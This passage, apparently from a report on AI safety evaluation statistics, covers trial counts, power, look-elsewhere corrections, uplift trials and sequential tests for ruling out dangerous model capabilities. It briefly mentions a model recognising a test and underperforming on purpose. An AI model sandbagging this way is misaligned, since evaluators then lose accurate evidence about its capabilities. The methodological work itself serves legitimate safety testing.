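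Physicists have this problem whenever they search for a particle of unknown mass. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reports an excess of photon pairs near a mass of 750 GeV in data from 2015. The excess had a significance of 3.9 standard deviations at that mass, and background alone would produce one at least that strong in about 1 in 21,000 experiments. But ATLAS had searched many masses and widths, and the chance that background would produce such an excess at any of them was about 1 in 56, a significance of 2.1 standard deviations. The excess did not reappear in the data from summer 2016, according to *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016).

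Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, call the ratio of these two probabilities the trial factor, which is about 370 here. Wilks's theorem cannot be used to calculate it, because the mass is not identifiable if there is no particle. Similarly, the good setup is not identifiable if the model lacks the capability.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes two simple corrections for separate tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value, *p*, by the number of tests, *N*, and is valid however the tests are related. The Šidák correction replaces *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* and is exact if the tests are independent. Setups that share tasks may not be independent, so Bonferroni is the safer choice.

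With ten setups, each must pass a test at the 0.5 percent level. In the 20-trial example, this raises the cutoff from four successes to five and lowers the power to detect a setup with a 30 percent success rate from 89 to 76 percent. By the Asimov formula, keeping 80 percent power takes 1.9 times as many trials per setup as it would with a single setup. With 100 setups it takes 2.8 times as many, so the trials needed per setup grow slowly as setups are added.

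A less demanding solution is to retest the best-scoring setup. The evaluator uses the first round only to choose a setup, then runs 20 extra trials with it and applies the ordinary cutoff of four. This returns the false alarm rate to 1.6 percent. Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend that physicists who scan their data for anything unusual follow the scan with a targeted search on independent data.

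A rule-out test needs no such correction if the evaluator requires the model to pass under every setup. A model that is dangerous under one setup would have to pass that setup's test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, no matter how many other setups are tested. But requiring more passes also makes harmless models more likely to fail. A model with a 5 percent success rate passes one 40-trial test 86 percent of the time but passes ten such tests only 23 percent of the time.

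The analogy with a mass scan is limited because physicists can search a whole range of masses with the data they already have, while an evaluator needs new trials for every setup and has no list of all possible setups. Neither correction therefore applies to setups that nobody built.

### A margin on the success rate

One reply to the objection is to assume a maximum value for *g* and state it. Physicists also allow a safety margin for searches they cannot count. Grosso and colleagues trace the discovery threshold of Z = 5 partly to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. With that many opportunities, weaker excesses were bound to appear by chance.

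A stricter significance would not protect against weak elicitation. In AISI's illustration, about 134 trials at the smaller budget would typically rule out a 20 percent success rate with a significance of 5, even though the model would exceed that rate at the larger budget. The margin has to apply to the success rate instead. To rule out *p** under the best setup, the evaluator must rule out a rate with odds *g* times smaller under the setup actually used.

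The next table does this for a dangerous rate of 20 percent, using some of the gains above as margins. The last row is the GPT-4 Turbo result from the start of the report.

| Gain assumed possible | Odds multiplied by | Rate to rule out | Trials needed if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 33% to 62.2% | 3.3 | 7.0% | 42 |
| 5% to 30% | 8.1 | 3.0% | 100 |
| 5% to 71% | 47 | 0.5% | 559 |

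The number of trials needed rises much faster with the margin if a harmless model sometimes succeeds. Without a margin, the formula gives 33 trials for an 80 percent chance of clearing a model with a 5 percent success rate. With the margin in the second row, the evaluator has to distinguish 5 percent from 7 percent, which takes about 940 trials. With either of the larger margins, no number of trials would clear the model. The evaluator would then need harder tasks, on which harmless models almost never succeed.

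A suitable margin depends on how good the evaluator's own setup is. An evaluator who already allows 50 million tokens has less to gain than one who allows 2 million. A developer could estimate *g* by comparing its released models' pre-release results with the best results anyone later achieved on the same tasks. This estimate may be too low for the next model, because newer models gain more from large token budgets.

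### Claims about a named class of setups

An evaluator can also limit the claim to the configuration tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the evaluator elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The evaluator could state that configuration openly, for example as up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a browser and a command line, feedback on each attempt, and no fine-tuning. Grosso and colleagues similarly ask physicists to always report which "elsewhere" they corrected for.

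Such a claim is useful only if the class includes what attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75 percent for linking its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. The review calls for specifics, such as how much computing power goes into fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, particularly with a version of the model that lacks safety training, but might not match a nation-state.

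The class will also go out of date as users invent better setups. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds and keep monitoring wherever they still control access. A developer that releases a model's weights loses that control, so it must do the elicitation work before release.

### Drawing setups by a fixed procedure

Within a named class, an evaluator can choose setups at random instead of relying on judgment, for example by listing the available scaffolds, tools, prompts and token budgets and drawing random combinations. Wilks, whose theorem underlies the Asimov formula, also published a rule in 1941 that gives the number of draws needed. Nuclear engineers have used it in safety assessments since the early 1990s, as *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) explains.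 With 95 percent confidence, the best of 29 random draws is in the top tenth of all setups in the class. Reaching the top twentieth with the same confidence takes 59 draws, and reaching the top hundredth takes 299.

Unlike the earlier between-setup model, which used a beta distribution, this rule makes no assumption about how success rates vary between setups, but it does assume that the evaluator knows each setup's true rate. In the example with one good setup in ten, testing 30 setups with ten trials each, or 35 with five, would keep the chance of seeing no successes below 5 percent.

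*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that the highest value can vary considerably when engineers repeat the procedure. The best of 29 setups might beat 90 percent of the class in one evaluation and 99.8 percent in another. Two careful teams could therefore report quite different rates for the same model.

Attackers will also try more than one setup. If an evaluator draws *J* setups and attackers draw *K* from the same class, each setup is equally likely to be the best, so the attackers have the best one with probability *K*/(*J* + *K*). To keep this probability at 5 percent, the evaluator must try 19 times as many setups as all the attackers combined, and more if the attackers search skilfully instead of at random. This may be feasible while only a few customers have access to the model, but not after a public release. A developer who runs the model on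 its own servers can still watch for better setups after release and repeat the test with them.

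## Are published evaluations large enough by this standard?

Many published evaluations have too few trials to rule out a low success rate, even under the one setup the evaluator used. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the policy claims attached to them. Kaur (2026) audited eight test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and concluded that they are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

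### Comparing two models and bounding one

Most of Kaur's suites consist of prompts that ask a model for something harmful, and a trial counts as a harm if the model complies. She assumed a harm rate of 1 percent for one model and 0.5 percent for another, then calculated each suite's power to detect the difference. The next table gives her results for four suites. The last column gives the harm rate that the exact test would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, if a model produced no harmful answers.

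| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Rate that a clean sheet rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

No suite reaches 80 percent power, which requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. The Asimov formula for a measured baseline agrees closely at this size, giving about 3,610.

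A developer who wants to show that a new model is safer than an old one has to distinguish two uncertain rates. Showing that one model's harm rate is below 1 percent is easier because the threshold is a fixed number. For that, 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough, and seven of the eight suites have more prompts than that. Kaur therefore argues that a suite can be too small to compare two models but still large enough to bound one model's harm rate.

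But this works only if the model gives no harmful answers. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5 percent would get through 299 prompts without a harmful answer only 22 percent of the time. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact test allows one harmful answer, and that model would pass only 27 percent of the time. The Asimov formula gives about 2,000 prompts for 80 percent power, which is fewer than the comparison needs but nearly four times as many as AdvBench has.

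### What a clean sheet proves

Kaur measures the strength of a result by how far it shifts the odds between an elevated harm rate, *p*_u, and an acceptable one, *p*_s. A clean sheet of *n* trials multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − *p*_u)/(1 − *p*_s)]^*n*.

No other result is as strong as evidence of safety. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that one result could produce within a fixed budget.

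For AdvBench, with an elevated rate of 1 percent and an acceptable rate of 0.5 percent, the factor is 0.073, so a run with no harmful responses divides the odds of the elevated rate by about 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a developer could not halve the odds if the elevated rate were below about 0.0014 percent. Kaur argues that if weapons-related harms are this rare, a larger benchmark won't help and the developer needs another kind of evidence. She does not claim that they are this rare, since their rates are largely unmeasured.

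For a clean sheet, Kaur's factor equals the binomial version of CLs, the physicists' stricter criterion for exclusion. In the example, the factor falls to 0.05 at 595 prompts, slightly more than AdvBench contains. Kaur instead sets the cutoff by how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is *L* times as bad, and the odds of the elevated rate were *O* before testing, the factor must be at most 1/(*L* × *O*). With *L* = 100 and even odds, the developer needs 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1 percent and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01 percent.

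She calculates that with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 percent, no harmful answers would provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is easy to misread because both results favour the acceptable rate. A model at 1 percent should produce about five harmful answers, so producing only one suggests a lower rate. With 520 prompts, a single harmful answer counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27 percent.

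### Why attack success is a poor measure

The formula also covers red teams, who adapt their attacks as they go. The two harm rates then become the probabilities that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If these are 90 and 10 percent, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list with harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. If the probability for a safe model is instead 85 percent, five failed campaigns in a row would divide the odds by less than eight. The success rate against unsafe models is 90 percent in both cases, so a developer who knows only that number can't tell how much a failed campaign should lower the odds.

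The same reasoning applies to capability tests. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with a small token budget and 30 percent of the time with a large one. If harmless models also succeed 5 percent of the time with the small budget, the factor is 1, and failed trials at that budget are no evidence of safety.

Kaur recommends measuring how often a procedure succeeds against a capable model by running it on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. She finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. A control can mislead if the new model recognises the test and underperforms while the control does not. The evaluator also has to count trials correctly, because a hundred prompts from an expert make up only one trial if each is based on the reply to the last.

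Kaur's audit has limited bearing on dangerous capabilities because the suites mostly test safeguards. A harmful reply to an AdvBench prompt shows that the model failed to refuse, but the reply might be useless to a competent attacker. Two of the suites in the table don't measure harmful replies. Kaur uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Judging capability evaluations requires looking at their own trial counts.

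Those counts can be hard to find. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports problems with 4 of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of responses were harmful.

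### Trial counts in current capability evaluations

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, so Claude Opus 4.6 must have failed all ten of its attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

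The next table applies the exact test to these results and to two from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1. Each limit holds separately at 95 percent confidence.

| Evaluation | Result | Rules out rates below | Rules out rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none | 26% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
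| DNA screening task, Mythos 5.1 | 1 of 10 | 0.5% | 39% |
| Chemistry experts giving Mythos 5.1 the top score | 0 of 3 | none | 63% |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model has the capability but too few to show that it lacks it. No earlier model had completed the attack, so a single success was a new result, and a model with a 30 percent success rate has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. However, a model with a 10 percent success rate would fail all ten 35 percent of the time, and ruling out that rate takes 29 consecutive failures.

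The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated attack, while the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement may be real, since the two versions are different models. But AISI did not say how many attempts the first version had, and if it also had ten, its true success rate could have been as high as 26 percent. AISI did warn against concluding from these failures that the model was bad at attacks of this kind.

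More attempts at each task would not help when an evaluation has too few tasks. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, but only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six are a random sample of long hacking tasks, the result rules out only success rates below 61 percent on such tasks. Showing a rate above 80 percent would require 14 tasks, all solved.

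The DNA screening task tests whether a model can design viral DNA that would pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic's lower threshold for concern requires a model to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens in the test, and Mythos 5.1 did so for one. Even a model with a 90 percent chance of success on each pathogen, independently of the others, would miss this threshold 65 percent of the time. The strict threshold did little harm here, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to help with known weapons and doubts that the test is a good proxy for real success.

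The company relies more on people for its negative judgment about novel weapons. In one exercise, five biologists each worked with an expert on language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two teams with a plant specialist from the three with a generalist. Five teams were too few for any ranking to establish a difference. There are ten possible pairs of teams, so even if the two specialist teams had ranked first and second, the p-value would have been 0.10. Anthropic drew the more worrying conclusion, that generalists with the model had largely closed the gap, so the small sample did not make the model look safer than it was.

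Anthropic combines many such results, and several weak tests can together make a strong one, as the channels of a collider search do. To combine them this way, Anthropic would have to state how likely each result would be if the model were dangerous. The number of trials also matters less when the developer applies the safeguards whatever the results. Anthropic did this for known weapons, and it restricted some biology capabilities in Mythos 5.1 even though it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

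### A randomised trial with people as the unit

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. It directly measures what the model adds to the tools an actor already has, but each statistical trial is now a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using safe materials. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the leading models of the time.

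The researchers chose the sample size in advance, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group for 90 percent power with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The Asimov formula for a measured baseline gives the same answer.

Five of 76 people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

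The researchers calculated the assumed rate of 18.8 percent from guessed success rates of 53 percent for growing cells, 58.5 percent for assembling DNA and 42 percent for producing the virus, allowing for some correlation between the first and the last. The first guess was close to the 55 percent of the internet group who succeeded at growing cells. The other two tasks proved much harder than the experts and the pilot tests had suggested. When success requires several steps in a row, as it does in most attacks, an error in the assumed rate for any step carries over to the final rate.

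The planned rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 3, meaning access to AI would triple the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the base rate they observed, the trial had about 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2. By the Asimov formula, 90 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have required about 435 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

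The researchers had registered a test based on the normal approximation, but it was unsuitable with so few successes. Before learning who had been in which group, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions without relying on large samples. An evaluator who plans with a large-sample formula should also name an exact test to fall back on.

The trial was inconclusive as a comparison because the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the roughly twofold increase that the researchers had planned to detect. It was more informative as a bound on one group. Four successes among 77 people rule out a completion rate above 11.5 percent for similar novices with the same models, which is far below the 40.4 percent in the plan. Kaur's distinction between comparing and bounding therefore applies to people as well. The bound does not apply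 to newer models or more skilled users.

Better forecasts would have helped only a little. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. A trial of this size would have about 75 percent power to detect that difference. The forecasts also came too late to affect the design. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the team running the trial first contacted the institute in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies instead.

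Enlarging such a trial is difficult. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. He proposes running trials about twice a year, rather than for every release, to check whether quicker benchmarks can be trusted. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since most of the costs are fixed.

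Other uplift studies are smaller. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested computer-based work with 10 people in one cohort and 47 in another. If the 47 had been split evenly and judged on a single pass-or-fail outcome, the study would have had about a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference that Hong and colleagues had planned for. But most of the 47 did only one task each, so there were fewer people per task.

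### What laws, codes and company frameworks require

No law, code or company framework for these evaluations appears to set a minimum number of trials or to require developers to state a test's power in advance. Some developers do set thresholds in advance, as OpenAI does with its indicative scores. Anthropic's threshold for two long virology tasks is a score of 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A threshold like this does not determine how many trials the developer needs before trusting a score close to it.

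Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less weight on using single thresholds to rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. This makes sense when the tests are poor proxies for real harm, but an overall assessment may not supply the rate that a power calculation needs.

The European Union comes closest to a formal requirement. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice describes how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. The code requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation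 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers.

A test with too few trials to detect the capability it is meant to measure arguably lacks internal validity, so a regulator could use the code to object to such a test. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also allows companies to use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk.

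Government guidance is no more specific about numbers. NAAIMES is a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing a number of test items and trials that balances power against cost. It names power analysis as a way to assess the number of items but sets no target. It also excludes agentic evaluations, expert assessments and uplift studies, although dangerous-capability evaluations rely heavily on all three. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, describes its draft guidance as a basis for voluntary practices.

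Researchers have proposed stricter reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist on which evaluators would justify their sample size, report the smallest effect they could detect and explain how they handled early stopping. Kaur's template for reporting clean sheets would require developers to fix the smallest detectable effect before testing and to report the power to detect it. She argues that developers already have most of the information it requires. It is harder to supply the rate at which the procedure succeeds against a model known to be capable, because measuring it requires running the positive control.

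## Which planning methods work when successes are rare?

To fill in Kaur's template, developers need a planning method that stays accurate when few trials succeed. Several such methods exist, and most are older than the Asimov formula. They differ mainly in how much the evaluator must know beforehand and how much testing they save.

### Exact power curves

If trials are identical and independent, the simplest method is to calculate the exact power at each success rate the model might have. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for claims that a capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a rate to rule out and finds the largest number of successes the test can allow. The power at any true rate is then the binomial probability of getting that many successes or fewer.

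For example, a test with 61 trials can rule out a 10 percent success rate if at most two trials succeed.

| True success rate | Chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 88% |
| 3% | 72% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 4.9% |

The calculation needs only the rate to rule out and a decision about which models the test should usually clear. A developer who wants to clear models with a 5 percent rate can see that 61 trials are too few. (The Asimov formula suggests about 185 for 80 percent power.)

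If tasks differ in difficulty or the evaluator uses several setups, simulation is easier.

### Simulating the whole design

To simulate a design, the planner draws a success rate for each setup from an assumed distribution, generates random results at those rates, and applies the evaluator's planned test. After several thousand repetitions, the share of simulated evaluations that pass is an estimate of the power. Repeating the simulation with a dangerous model gives the false positive rate.

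Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials and treats them as independent. The exact test rules out a 20 percent success rate if at most 13 trials succeed, and it wrongly clears a model with that rate 4.7 percent of the time. Now suppose that success rates vary between setups, with a dangerous average of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance of clearing the model is still about 5 percent with 20 setups of five trials each, but it rises to about 7 percent with five setups of 20 trials and about 15 percent with a single setup.

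The planner can then correct the test by allowing fewer successes. For the design with five setups, allowing 12 instead of 13 lowers the false positive rate to about 4 percent, but it also lowers the power to clear a model with a true average of 10 percent from about 83 to 76 percent.

The chance of clearing a dangerous model depends on the assumed variation between setups. If a change of setup shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, a variation of 5 percentage points at a 10 percent success rate becomes about 9 points at 20 percent. The original five-setup test would then clear a dangerous model about 12 percent of the time. A planner should simulate several values for the variation and choose a cutoff that works for all the plausible ones.

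Researchers who study language models already use simulations to plan their studies, though their assumptions come from different sources. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) based its simulations on a pool of sessions with one model. With 50 runs per condition, the study had at least 98 percent power to detect a shift of 15 percentage points, and between 70 and 99 percent power to detect a 10-point shift, depending on which feature of the files varied. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) had no earlier work to draw on, so it simulated small, medium and large effects with between 200 and 350 questions. An evaluator with a new kind of task also has no earlier work to draw on.

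A simulation can also overstate a study's power if it does not match the planned analysis. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, simulated tests that pooled eight prompts and three models. Those tests had 72 observations after three runs, and their power soon approached its maximum. But a comparison using one model and one prompt, with five runs per condition, had only 15 to 19 percent power to detect a large effect. If a developer will make a separate claim about each capability, the planner needs to simulate the test for each claim separately.

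The precision of a simulated power estimate also depends on the number of repetitions. The pooled simulations used 200, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the power is near 80 percent. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

### Wald's sequential test

Both of these methods fix the number of trials in advance. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, instead checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for either hypothesis. Its thresholds account for the repeated checks, so they don't inflate the error rates.

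To rule out a 10 percent success rate when a harmless model would have 2 percent, the evaluator keeps track of how many times more likely the results are at 2 percent than at 10 percent. After *k* successes in *n* trials, this ratio is

R = (0.02/0.10)^*k* × (0.98/0.90)^(*n* − *k*).

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.089 and each success divides it by five, so one success cancels about 19 failures.

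Let α be the acceptable chance of clearing a dangerous model, and β the acceptable chance of failing to clear a harmless one. Wald's rule is to

- clear the model when R reaches (1 − β)/α,
- stop without clearing it when R falls to β/(1 − α), and
- run another trial otherwise.

With α = 5 percent and β = 10 percent, the thresholds are 18 and 0.105. The evaluator can work out the stopping points before testing:

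| Successes so far | Clear the model at trial | Stop without clearing if this success came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | never |
| 1 | 54 | never |
| 2 | 74 | 13 |
| 3 | 94 | 33 |

A model passes the test if it fails all of its first 34 trials. If it succeeds once, it cannot pass until trial 54. A second success at trial 10 would end the test, and the developer could not make the safety claim.

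Adding up the probabilities of all the possible paths gives the exact performance of this test. It clears a model with a 2 percent rate 94 percent of the time, after an average of 50 trials. If the true rate is 10 percent, the average is 30. The closest fixed design needs 76 trials for 93 percent power, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer trials for a harmless model and 60 percent fewer for a dangerous one.

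The saving for a harmless model agrees with the figure of up to 40 percent from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents after an update, reports a saving of about half. In its example, an agent should pass 90 percent of its tests, and a fixed test needs about 109 trials to detect a drop to 80 percent. An SPRT would need about 52 on average if the agent is still fine. *AgentAssay* gives an average of 34 if the agent has got worse, but this looks too low because Wald's approximation gives about 54.

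No other test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average than the SPRT when the model's true success rate equals either of the two rates being tested. This guarantee doesn't cover success rates in between. In the example, testing a model with a 5 percent success rate takes 60 trials on average and has a 23 percent chance of taking more than 76. Even at a 2 percent success rate, the chance of taking more than 76 trials is about 10 percent.

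An evaluator with a deadline therefore needs to cap the number of trials. Suppose the test stops at trial 94, and the evaluator does not clear the model if the result is still undecided. This rule cannot raise a dangerous model's chance of passing. Because Wald's thresholds are approximate, the uncapped test in the example has a 5.2 percent chance of clearing a model with a 10 percent rate, slightly more than intended. With the cap, that chance is 4.9 percent, and the chance of clearing a harmless model is 90 percent.

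### Testing in batches

A sequential test can take longer than a fixed test even if it uses fewer trials on average, because each trial has to wait for the previous result. A fixed test can run all its trials at once. If an attempt takes eight hours, 50 attempts in a row take nearly 17 days. SecureBio had 18 days in total to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra.

Running the trials in two batches can provide much of the reduction in trials without the wait. In the running example, the evaluator could start with 34 trials, clear the model if none succeeds, and stop without clearing it if four or more do. If one, two or three succeed, the evaluator runs another 50 trials and clears the model if there are three or fewer successes in total. This plan has 92 percent power and clears a model with a 10 percent success rate 4.7 percent of the time. It uses 59 trials on average for a harmless model, and about half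 of such evaluations end after the first batch.

The planner has to calculate the error rates for the two batches together. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), a guide from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, shows why. In its example, a manufacturer tests 20 devices from a lot and accepts the lot if at least 16 survive. If only 14 or 15 survive, the manufacturer tests 20 more and accepts the lot if at least 33 of the 40 survive. The guide points out that this second chance raises the probability of accepting a good lot (90 percent reliability) from 95.7 to 98.2 percent. By the same calculation, it also raises the probability of accepting a bad lot (80 percent reliability) from 63 to 67 percent. In an AI evaluation, a second batch without a stricter cutoff would similarly make dangerous models more likely to pass.

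### Newer stopping rules

*Anytime-valid* tests allow an evaluator to check the results and stop at any point. Many of them work like a bet. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each result, at odds that would be fair or worse if the model were dangerous. In that case the money would not grow on average, so the chance of its ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5 percent. Wald's ratio R is an example, and an evaluator who wants a strict 5 percent guarantee without a cap can raise the upper threshold from 18 to 20. A model then needs 36 failures in a row to pass.

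*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves a lower limit on how many prompts such a test needs on average, and gives a test that reaches this limit as the permitted error rate shrinks. *agent-risk* (2026), which covers changes to AI agents, similarly finds that SPRTs approach the smallest possible number of live episodes for certifying a harm rate. A cleverer stopping rule therefore has little room to improve on Wald's test, at least when the error limits are strict. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, adds that the savings depend on how difficult the decision is. A model close to the threshold will take many trials under any rule.

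*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes Bayesian rules that stop testing when an estimate is precise enough or when the probability of a hypothesis crosses a boundary. A Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping does not affect it. But this does not limit how often a dangerous model passes. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and clears the model as soon as the probability of a rate above 20 percent falls below 5 percent. A model whose rate is exactly 20 percent would pass within 40 trials about 12 percent of the time. The rule guarantees only that the evaluator's conclusions are right on average over models drawn from the prior. That guarantee is of little use if the prior is too optimistic about the models developers build.

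All these rules can also fail if the trials change during the test. *Knowing When to Stop* gives the examples of a model that drifts and an evaluator who chooses later items based on earlier results. An evaluator who improves the elicitation setup halfway through has the same problem and should restart the count.

### Testing several capabilities

Testing for several capabilities, like trying several setups, creates more chances of an error. Here the error is wrongly clearing a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections, the Bonferroni correction and a less strict one named after Simes.

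With ten capabilities and the Bonferroni correction, ruling out a 10 percent success rate takes 51 trials without a success for each capability, compared with 29 without the correction. Simes's method compares the smallest p-value with a tenth of 5 percent, the next smallest with two tenths, and so on, up to the largest with the full 5 percent. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous in all ten ways. On its own, the method does not identify which capabilities are absent. It also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

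As with several setups, no correction is necessary if the developer will release the model only after it passes every test.

### Averaging power over uncertain rates

A planner who is unsure which success rate to assume can calculate the power at several rates and average the results, weighting each rate by how plausible it is. Medical statisticians call this average the assurance of a trial.

For example, a detection test with 23 trials and a 5 percent baseline requires four successes. Its exact power is 70 percent if the true rate is 20 percent. If the planner instead treats true rates of 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent as equally likely, the power ranges from 19 to 95 percent and averages 58 percent. Increasing the trials to 60 raises the average to 79 percent.

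The average power is a more realistic forecast than the power at one convenient rate, and it helps a developer choose a budget. But the average can hide low power at some rates. Even with 60 trials, the power is only 39 percent if the true rate is 10 percent. If a 10 percent rate would be dangerous, high power at a 30 percent rate does not make up for that. The planner should also report the power at the lowest dangerous rate.

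The average also has a ceiling in a rule-out test. If the evaluator believes there is a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous, the overall probability of clearing it cannot exceed about 72 percent, no matter how many trials are run. A developer who planned for 80 percent would never reach that target and might be tempted to loosen the test.

Somebody also has to supply the weights. In the Cybench pilot, two groups of experts disagreed about whether any exercise would show a dangerous ability, and averaging their opinions would produce a figure that neither group believed. In such a case, it would be better to calculate the assurance separately for each group.

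### Learning the rates from a pilot

An evaluator can avoid some of the guesswork by running a small pilot test on the model before choosing the number of trials. This means testing the model before the plan is complete, which the evaluator could avoid by running the pilot on an older model.

A small pilot provides little information about rare successes. A model with a 2 percent success rate has a 67 percent chance of failing every trial in a 20-trial pilot. An evaluator who then assumed a rate of zero would choose 29 trials to rule out a 10 percent success rate, and the power would be only 56 percent. If the pilot does contain a success, the estimated rate is at least 5 percent, more than double the true rate. Pilots are better for finding out what a trial costs, whether the scoring works, and which tasks are too easy or too hard.

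Pilot results can also distort the main evaluation if the evaluator uses them to choose the test's design and then counts them in the final result. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 pilot trials and sets the total number of trials, including the pilot, by how many succeed. The total is 29 with no successes allowed if the pilot had none, 46 with one allowed if it had one, 61 with two allowed if it had two, and 76 with three allowed if it had three. Each design has a false positive rate below 5 percent when fixed in advance, but choosing among them after the pilot gives a model with a 10 percent success rate a 6.9 percent chance of passing.

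The simplest solution is to leave the pilot results out of the final test, but this wastes 20 trials. An evaluator who needs those trials can instead use a two-batch plan like the earlier one, fixing every rule before the first trial.

### Splitting a long task into milestones

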